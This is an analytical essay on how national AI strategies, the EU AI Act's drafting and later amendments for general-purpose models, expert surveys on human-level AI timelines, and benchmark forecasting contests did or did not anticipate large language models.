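China's planners came closest to describing what happened, with goals that together read like a specification for a large language model. The State Council called for "data-driven cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at the core" and for software that would understand and generate language in many styles, languages and subject areas. It also asked for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data.

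But the State Council did not put them together. It listed them among eight "basic theories" and eight "key general technologies", alongside quantum computing, virtual reality, swarm intelligence and chips modelled on the brain. A list that long was likely to include whatever succeeded. The planners also expected machines to store knowledge in very large, explicit maps of facts and relationships, whereas a language model learns from text and stores the result in a form that people find hard to inspect. The planners rightly recognized that language was important, but they did not predict ChatGPT.

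The Commission planned to offer its automatic translation service to national administrations in 2019, set aside an extra €10 million to collect text in languages less common on the web, and expected governments to use chatbots. The German government put quotation marks around machine "understanding" of language, but it anticipated a coming problem by promising research into detecting automatically generated content. Neither the Commission nor the German government suggested that one system might do most of these jobs.

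The Chinese and British documents came too early to draw on much evidence that separate language tasks might not need separate systems. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a month before the Chinese plan. More evidence was available by the time Germany published its strategy in November 2018 and the EU published its plan in December. In June 2018 OpenAI had published the first GPT, which learned from unlabelled text before being adapted to various tasks, and in October Google's BERT had set records on eleven language tasks in a similar way. Although few officials would have rewritten a national strategy because of two research papers, this evidence was public before either document appeared.

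### Spending plans as evidence of expectations

A defender of these governments could object that a strategy is a spending plan, which lists what a government intends to fund and need not describe every technology it expects. If so, omitting language models is much weaker evidence of continuity bias than stating that such models would not arrive.

A national strategy's omission of general-purpose language models is weak evidence that the government did not expect them, unless governments that did expect them would nearly always have mentioned them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government expecting such models would leave them out half the time, and one not expecting them would leave them out 95 percent of the time. An omission would then multiply the odds that the government did not expect them by only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5).

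The dated targets support the objection, because most of them concern money and organization. Germany promised about €3 billion by 2025, at least 100 new professorships and a network of at least twelve research centres. Digital Watch's *Germany updates its AI strategy* reports that it later raised the sum to €5 billion. The Commission wanted access to a million sequenced genomes across the EU by 2022, but the network for sharing them had not been built by then. China's target for its core AI industry in 2025 was 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). By official figures the industry passed that mark early, but a government can meet a revenue target without foreseeing which products will earn the money.

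The State Council did set one target that came close to addressing capability, which was for some of China's AI technologies to reach a world-leading level by 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. It is reasonable to count the target as met, although it was easier to meet because it covered only "some" technologies.

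The German government explicitly declined to forecast. It said it was "impossible to make reliable predictions" about how AI research would develop over the next few years, so it chose to support a broad research community over particular methods. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it would be unfair to call it continuity bias.

The objection is a weaker defence of the other two European documents, because both make claims about the technology. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote of "little to no progress", and the European Commission explained that AI automates decisions in the domain where it has learned. These claims are not dated predictions, but neither body saw any sign that narrow systems were about to become much broader. The case for continuity bias is therefore moderate for the Lords and the Commission, and weak for Germany and China.

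### Data, computing power, talent and adoption

The European Commission called data "the raw material for AI" in the covering document to its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It explained that a larger data set lets a system find subtler patterns, and gave the example of software that learns from medical images to detect skin cancer. Such software usually needs examples that people have labelled, so whoever holds good records has an advantage. The Commission proposed up to €1 billion after 2020 for a common European data space, and planned a shared database of cancer images. The Lords committee similarly worried that large companies would monopolize data.

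None of these documents states that labelled data was the main constraint on AI, and China's interest in unsupervised learning suggests a different view. But the European plans make most sense if progress depends on collecting the right records for each task. Language models weakened that assumption. A model that learns by predicting the next word needs no labels, because the text itself supplies the answers. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned this way from text on the web. In a later UK Parliament transcript, a witness described the data behind such models as "the whole of the internet". Data still mattered, and OpenAI paid people to write and rank answers before it released ChatGPT, but a store of European industrial and medical records would not have helped much in building it.

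The emphasis on computing power held up much better. The German government attributed recent progress in machine learning to exponential growth in hardware and its use on large volumes of data. The Commission called a European network of supercomputers critical for AI. Villani asked for a French supercomputer designed for AI research. France built one, named Jean Zay, and in 2022 an international group used it to train BLOOM, an open language model as large as GPT-3. China's State Council admitted in 2017 that the country lacked high-end chips. That weakness became far more serious in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

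The planners did not foresee the scale of later investment. In 2018 the European Commission hoped that total public and private investment in AI in the EU would reach €20 billion a year over the following decade. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres alone.

All four documents treated skilled people as scarce. The Lords committee wanted more visas and doctoral places, the State Council said China's supply of leading researchers fell far short of demand, and the Commission worried about Europeans leaving for Silicon Valley. By 2025 companies were reportedly offering a few researchers more than $100 million each. These offers count against Edgerton's fear of scientists without jobs, at least at the top of the profession, but are much weaker evidence about the prospects of an ordinary computing graduate.

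The strategies were also right to assume that businesses would adopt AI slowly. The German government observed that most firms, especially small ones, had no experience with AI, and planned for advisers to contact at least 1,000 companies a year. The Commission proposed up to €900 million for local centres where firms could get technical help. The Lords committee compared AI to electricity, which began with niche uses and only gradually became fundamental to the economy. In 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, only about 13.5 percent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, according to the EU's statistical office. Individuals adopted it much faster, without advisers or local centres, because they needed little more than a web browser to use a general-purpose chatbot.

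## The European Union's draft AI Act of 2021

In its 2018 plan, the European Commission assumed that an AI system automates decisions in the domain where it has learned. On 21 April 2021 it proposed a law based on much the same assumption, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). The law would bind companies in every member state once the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, had agreed on a text. The proposal contained no predictions about what AI would be able to do. But a law also has to fit systems that nobody has built yet, so the drafters' categories show what they expected to stay the same.

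### Sorting AI by intended use

The Commission sorted AI systems by use. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to allow others only under strict conditions. Software that screens job applicants counted as high-risk, so its maker would have to test and document it before sale. The maker of a chatbot would only have to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine, and a spam filter would face no special rules.

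The draft classified a system by comparing its "intended purpose" with a list of high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission defined intended purpose as the use the provider intended, including the specific context, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An advantage of this method is that a rule about hiring software does not go out of date when programmers change how such software works.

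OpenAI had presented GPT-3 eleven months before the proposal and was already selling access to it. Customers could use the model to write advertisements, answer medical questions or rank job applicants, though OpenAI had not designed it specifically for any of these tasks. If a small firm turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool, the tool would clearly be high-risk, but it was unclear who would have to meet the requirements. The firm would not have trained the model and could not inspect the training data, while OpenAI would never have offered a hiring tool. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) compares trying to fit such systems into the law to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

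Under the transparency rules, people who used AI to make realistic fake images, audio or video would have to label them, but this requirement did not cover text, which was what GPT-3 produced.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| August 2021 | Replies to the public consultation | Warnings about the gap |
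| 29 November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's text | Explicit exemption |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with details left for later |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties written into the law itself |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for all models, stricter ones for the most capable |
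| 12 July 2024 | Publication of the final law | The same two levels |

The consultation produced clear warnings. On 4 August, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). The institute expected later systems to be even more general than GPT-3 and wanted providers to assess all of a system's uses. Six days later, researchers at Cambridge and Valencia responded to the consultation with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They named GPT-3, described the problem of the small firm and the large provider, and urged the Commission to settle the question immediately, while such systems still had a small share of the market.

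Clarke and colleagues also found a weakness in the Commission's method for keeping the law current. The Commission could add new high-risk uses, but only within the eight listed areas and only if they were at least as risky as uses already on the list. As an example of what this would miss, they imagined a digital assistant that gives people important financial, legal or medical advice. Within two years, many people were using ChatGPT this way.

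The first official response made the gap explicit instead of closing it. It came in late 2021 from Slovenia, which held the Council's six-month rotating presidency and was therefore responsible for drafting its compromises. Under the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), general-purpose systems had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling one would not trigger any of the law's requirements. A company that put such a system to a high-risk use would become its provider and take on all the duties. The original provider would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

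Slovenia's text follows the logic of product law, in which the maker of a finished machine is responsible for its parts. That works if the maker can test the parts, but a small firm could not test GPT-3 thoroughly. In a brief on general-purpose AI dated 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT's release, Mozilla (2022) warned that the proposals could leave small firms, rather than the original providers, with the burden of compliance.

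France took over the presidency in January 2022. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), it proposed treating general-purpose models separately from other AI. In May, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered draft articles. In June, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) complained that the Council's first compromise text still did not address the harms from general-purpose systems.

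The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, and 27 governments would not have negotiated a position in that time, so ChatGPT had little or no influence on the Council's decision to regulate general-purpose AI. The decision was cautious, in that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, but only after a later legal act had specified how (European Commission summary, *Council of EU*).

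ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Parliament's text went further than the Council's and covered foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* lists the main duties for providers, who would have to identify and reduce risks before release and register their models in an EU database. Providers of models that generated content would also have to have safeguards against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted training material.

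Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted this approach in the autumn. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls it one of the most controversial parts of the talks, which ended on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final law defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider sells it, so a provider can no longer avoid the rules by not specifying a purpose.

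Providers of such models must now keep technical documentation, give information to developers who build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties, unless their model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of society, such as help with large cyberattacks. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

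### The computing threshold

Under the final law, officials presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 33 times as many as GPT-3's. Training computation is a convenient measure because a company knows it before anyone has used the model, but the exact threshold was a compromise. Ten days before the agreement, the presidency of the Council of the EU had suggested 10²⁶ in *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, which is above the final threshold but below the one the presidency suggested.

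Setting a fixed threshold amounts to forecasting that a given amount of computing will keep producing the same capability. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations today, but better training methods could match it next year with a tenth as many. The new model would be just as capable but would fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, since they let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

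The final Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. These powers are much broader than the one in the 2021 draft, which only allowed the Commission to add entries to existing categories.

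It is less certain that the Commission will use these powers fast enough. Clarke and colleagues had pointed out that arms control regimes struggled to update their lists in time, and the Berkman Klein Center doubted that delegated acts alone could keep pace with AI. Changing the threshold also does not help if the computing used after training starts to matter. Two months after the law was published, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, and a training threshold does not count the computing that such a model uses on each answer.

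The lawmakers left the details of compliance to a voluntary code of practice, which officials can revise without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta declined and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

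The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Critics doubt that it has enough staff to check the answers. The AI Office employs more than 125 people, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, signatories of an open letter to EU leaders objected that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

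The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, do not yet apply. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues that the EU has only gained time. The Commission is therefore enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which its draft left out, before most of the rules in the draft.

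### Foresight, attention or design

*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a 2023 analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives the familiar account of what went wrong, which is that the draft might have seemed appropriate for the technology of April 2021 but "did not anticipate" ChatGPT. Bruegel attributes this mismatch to EU product liability law, which is largely based on the assumption that a product has one well-defined purpose.

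Uuk answers that critics had spotted the gap by August 2021 and that the EU filled it before the law was final. In his account, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued some of the warnings and helped to shape the rules, so he is not a neutral source. But the consultation replies and the Council's position confirm his main point about the dates.

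Bruegel is right about the structure but too generous to the Commission about the timing. The draft was already a poor fit for products on sale when it came out. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Mozilla noted that many ordinary cloud services, such as models for detecting objects in images, also came without a specified purpose. It was possible to see that one model could have many uses without predicting ChatGPT. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 first published in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had even argued that large models would become "vital components" of future AI systems because developers could plug them in.

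The Commission, like almost everyone else, failed to foresee how many people would use a general-purpose model. This was a failure to predict deployment, but the law could have covered such models without that prediction, because a provider's duties need not depend on how many users it has.

Lack of attention explains more, though it explains the Council's delay better than it explains the original draft. The Commission had set out its approach to risk in a white paper of February 2020, three months before GPT-3, and apparently did not rethink it in the following year. The consultation replies arrived after the Commission had published the draft, so it cannot have overlooked them when writing it. The Council had those replies for almost four months before Slovenia wrote its exemption. Uuk calls that text an early hint that the structure had a gap. This is generous, because officials had recognized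 the gap and proposed to leave the original providers outside the law. The Council took another year to reverse this.

The draft's main failure was its design, in which the Commission tied a company's duties to the purpose the company declared and limited its own power of revision to new uses of the same kind. The Commission expected AI to spread to more tasks but did not allow for a change in what counts as an AI product. This is a form of continuity bias, and the evidence for it is stronger than in the 2018 plan because the counterexample was already on the market. Regulating by use was incomplete rather than wrong, and it survives in the final law alongside the rules for models.

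The law did adapt, as Uuk claims, but partly through luck. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, while Parliament was still working on its text, and the Berkman Klein Center asks how often lawmakers can count on such timing. If ChatGPT had arrived two years later, the EU would probably still have had some rules for general-purpose models, since the Council had already agreed to them. They would have been closer to the Council's version, with the details left to a later act.

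## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Surveys of AI researchers provide more direct evidence of expectations than the categories in the AI Act, because respondents attach years and probabilities to events that people can later check. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, has led four rounds of the best-known survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related one in 2019. Respondents gave dates for HLMI, which nobody can score yet, and for 32 short-term milestones, such as folding laundry or writing simple computer code, most of which have now fallen due. (Forecasts of exact test scores are easier to check, but they began later.)

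### Who answered, and what HLMI meant

For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. They defined HLMI as the point at which machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. This definition is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so someone who answered both surveys with the same beliefs should have given a later date in this one. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the answers are forecasts of capability.

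| Survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang) | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 20% | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

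*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) used a looser definition of HLMI: machines able to do almost every task that people do now. AI Impacts warns in its summary of the next round, *2022 expert survey on progress in ai*, that such rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the rest. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change may be due to chance, but there is no sign that GPT-2's release had made these researchers expect HLMI sooner.

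Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the dates in the table from the years in which the average reached 10 or 50 percent. The dates are therefore not a typical respondent's answers, and the average hides a great deal of disagreement. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North American universities gave it the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

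Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, relies on the 2023 survey's median and cautions that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

The evidence for that kind of bias is weak. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they kept the invitations vague and, in 2023, paid participants $50. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The shortage of industry researchers may matter more. In the samples the team compared for 2023, people working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Companies were building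 the largest models by then, so the survey probably missed many of the people who had seen the newest systems before the public did.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace's team asked every question about timing in two ways. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of an event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for HLMI, because of a typing error). A consistent forecaster would give matching answers, because both versions concern the same beliefs.

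Researchers forecast later dates when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that the median respondent asked for a year put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30 percent chance within 40 years. The gap was wider in 2023. The combined answers of those asked for years put an even chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the combined answers of those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Perhaps asking "how many years until" encourages people to take the event for granted, though the surveys do not test this. Nobody has shown which version gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts averages the two.

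Asking about jobs instead of tasks had an even larger effect. Some respondents gave dates for the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should not come later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one difference is that respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time before giving a date for full automation.

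A critic can quote 2116 to argue that researchers expect too little change, and a defender can quote 2040 from the same survey. Neither date alone is good evidence of what the field believed. Comparing surveys from different years is safer, provided the wording and mix of questions stay the same.

### The 13-year fall in the HLMI median

AI researchers' median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, although GPT-3 was released between them. In the next survey, fourteen months later, the median was 2047.

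Researchers had changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive. The wording of the question was the same, and although the 2023 survey added authors from four more venues, those from the original two gave almost the same dates as the newcomers. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With extreme answers trimmed, Grace and colleagues found that the average time to an even chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years among respondents who named years, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 17.

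AI Impacts called the interval "an eventful fourteen months", and it included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nobody asked the respondents why their views had changed, but these releases seem the most likely reason.

The fall looks less dramatic as a change in probability. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33 percent by 2047, compared with the 50 percent that the 2023 respondents gave for that year. When a forecast is spread over many decades, a rise of about 17 percentage points can move the median by 13 years. The 10 percent date moved by only two years, and the dates for the 32 short-term milestones moved earlier by one year on average, although 11 of them moved later.

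A large revision does not prove that the earlier forecast was biased. Unbiased forecasters also revise their views when they learn something new, but they cannot know beforehand in which direction. The 2023 revision suggests that most researchers had not expected systems as good as ChatGPT and GPT-4 so soon, but it does not show that the new forecast of 2047 is right.

The survey allows a rough comparison between respondents' direct forecasts and the trend they saw in their own work. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their area of AI had covered since they entered it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 in the direct forecast for HLMI. Sixty percent of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17 percent thought it had been faster in the first half.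 The direct forecast was thus slightly more cautious than the trend respondents described, but some extra delay is reasonable because HLMI requires machines to master every task.

### Levermore's scoring of the short-term milestones

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly achieved each milestone by February 2023. He used only the answers of respondents who had named years.

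He estimated that the researchers expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to have happened, and he judged that 10 had, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 15. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. He then tested whether they would have done better by expecting slower or faster progress. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.2 raised the score to 0.25, and by 1.5 raised it to 0.27. Shortening the waits by the same factors gave 0.24 and 0.29. The researchers seem to have got the overall pace about right.

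The scoring method is crude, as Levermore acknowledges. If respondents saw a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10 percent. Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead gives scores of about 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for waits 1.5 times as long and 0.25 for waits shortened by the same factor. The order is the same, but the differences are much smaller. With only 32 milestones, many of which depend on the same advances, the gap of 0.01 between the first two scores cannot rule out that the researchers were somewhat too hopeful.

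Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31, and concluded that the researchers had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. He used only one shuffle, which overstated their advantage. The average over all possible shuffles, using his rounded forecasts, is about 0.27. Four of the eight milestones to which the researchers gave at least an even chance came true, compared with six of the other 24. Their ranking was better than chance, but a forecaster who had given every milestone a probability of 31 percent, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21.

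The errors have a clear pattern. About 70 percent of the total comes from six milestones that Levermore scored as 10 percent forecasts and that came true anyway:

- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining the moves in a computer game
- transcribing speech in noisy conditions
- making a video of a scene from a new angle

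Most of these involve language or code. The researchers were too optimistic about StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry, all of which they had given at least an even chance. In Levermore's summary, progress was faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

The result for games may be partly an artifact, because respondents forecast what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, while Levermore could count only what laboratories had done and announced. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of StarCraft players but did not reliably beat the best, and the company then moved on to other work. Few well-funded teams were still working on Angry Birds. Levermore accepts that his count is probably conservative for this reason. He also warns that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy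 over 40.

Several of Levermore's verdicts were open to dispute, and he changed two after readers objected. The most important disagreement concerns the Python milestone, which was to write an algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models' training data had contained many copies of quicksort. Levermore counted the milestone as met because he took "given" to refer to the request and not to the training, but a critic could reasonably disagree. Others thought he should have counted the high-school essay milestone, which he had marked as not met because there was no documented case of such an essay receiving high marks.

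Rejecting the Python milestone would lower the score to 0.19, and accepting the essay would raise it to 0.24. The date of the exercise also mattered, because ChatGPT was less than three months old and Levermore relied on it for at least one verdict. "About right" fairly describes the record in early 2023, but a slightly different cut-off or stricter readings could easily have produced a different answer.

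### Five milestones in 2026

The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. By then, the median date that respondents who named years gave for a 50% chance had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones. The five milestones below include some of the largest errors in both directions, so they do not measure overall accuracy. The dates in the last column are new judgments, not Levermore's or the survey team's.

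| Milestone | Even chance by | Chance given for the first ten years | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 50% | Mid-2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 25% | March 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | November 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | October 2026, in part |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Late 2021 | 55% | Not yet |

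The two columns of forecasts come from different halves of the sample, so they sometimes differ. For the essay, respondents who named years expected a 50 percent chance within seven years, while those who named probabilities gave only a 25 percent chance within ten.

OpenAI presented Codex, a language model trained on public code, in July 2021. It could write short Python functions from English descriptions and could easily write simple sorting algorithms. On Levermore's reading of the milestone, this was about five years earlier than the median forecast.

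Respondents who named years got the essay forecast almost exactly right. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays and is taken by American high-school students for college credit. The milestone also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 looked for copied text rather than new text of the kind GPT-4 wrote.

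Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, and in most years the median score is very low. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, but Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score on new Olympiad problems in July 2025 makes it unlikely that memorization explains much of the result. The median respondent had given AI only a 10 percent chance of reaching this level within 15 years, and it took nine and a half.

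The theorem milestone required AI to prove publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This work was routine and largely autonomous, but people chose the problems, so it is safer to count the milestone as partly met. Even that partial result came about 40 years before the median date.

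Robots are still behind the forecast for laundry. In October 2024, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, showed a robot folding clothes from a dryer, and a year later it had one that could fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. Both robots were much slower than a shop employee, and the milestone requires equal speed. This judgment is less certain than the others, because companies release selected videos more often than measured comparisons.

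### Where the researchers went wrong

The surveys do not support the claim that experts always underestimate AI. In early 2023 the researchers' count of milestones was close to correct, their forecast for essay writing was good, and they expected robots to fold laundry years before robots could. Their large misses were mostly in language, code and mathematics. Most of the misses in language and code were by a few years, while the forecasts for mathematics were off by decades.

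Respondents who named years had given the theorem milestone a 10 percent chance by 2026, so the results do not quite prove the two mathematical forecasts wrong. But the Putnam result came even earlier in its forecast range. Because both results depended on the same general improvement in reasoning, they count as more than one surprise but less than two independent ones.

More tellingly, the researchers hardly revised these forecasts after ChatGPT's release. Among respondents who named years, those surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about six years earlier than those surveyed in 2022 had, but their date for proving publishable theorems was unchanged. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents chose jobs in computing and mathematics more often than any other category.

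The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a separate 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, though a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit.

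## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

Levermore's judgment of the AI researchers depended partly on how he interpreted loosely worded milestones, such as writing simple Python code. Benchmark score forecasts need less interpretation, because anyone can look up the best published score on a given date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of this kind, and the first results were very surprising.

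### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

In *Language models surprised us*, a post on Cotra's AI blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper explain the two most important tests, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong American high-school students, and a system has to produce the answer itself. Computer-science students who tried 20 of the problems in an hour, without calculators, scored between 40 and 90 percent. The best model in 2021 scored 6.9 percent. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Guessing gives about 25 percent, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, and experts answering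 in their own subjects would score about 90 percent.

For each score, participants gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. A forecaster might put 5 percent of the probability on scores below 8, 45 percent on 8 to 13, 45 percent on 13 to 20, and 5 percent on scores above 20. The median is then 13, and the 90 percent interval runs from 8 to 20. A result of 18 would be mildly surprising, but a result of 50 would mean the forecaster had been far too confident.

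| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' combined 90 percent intervals. Video recognition improved slightly faster than they expected, and resistance to altered images improved more slowly.

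The forecasters expected MATH scores to rise quickly, almost doubling in the first year and then reaching 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt thought this bold, and wrote in 2021 that he was not sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50 percent. AI systems reached 50 percent in 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

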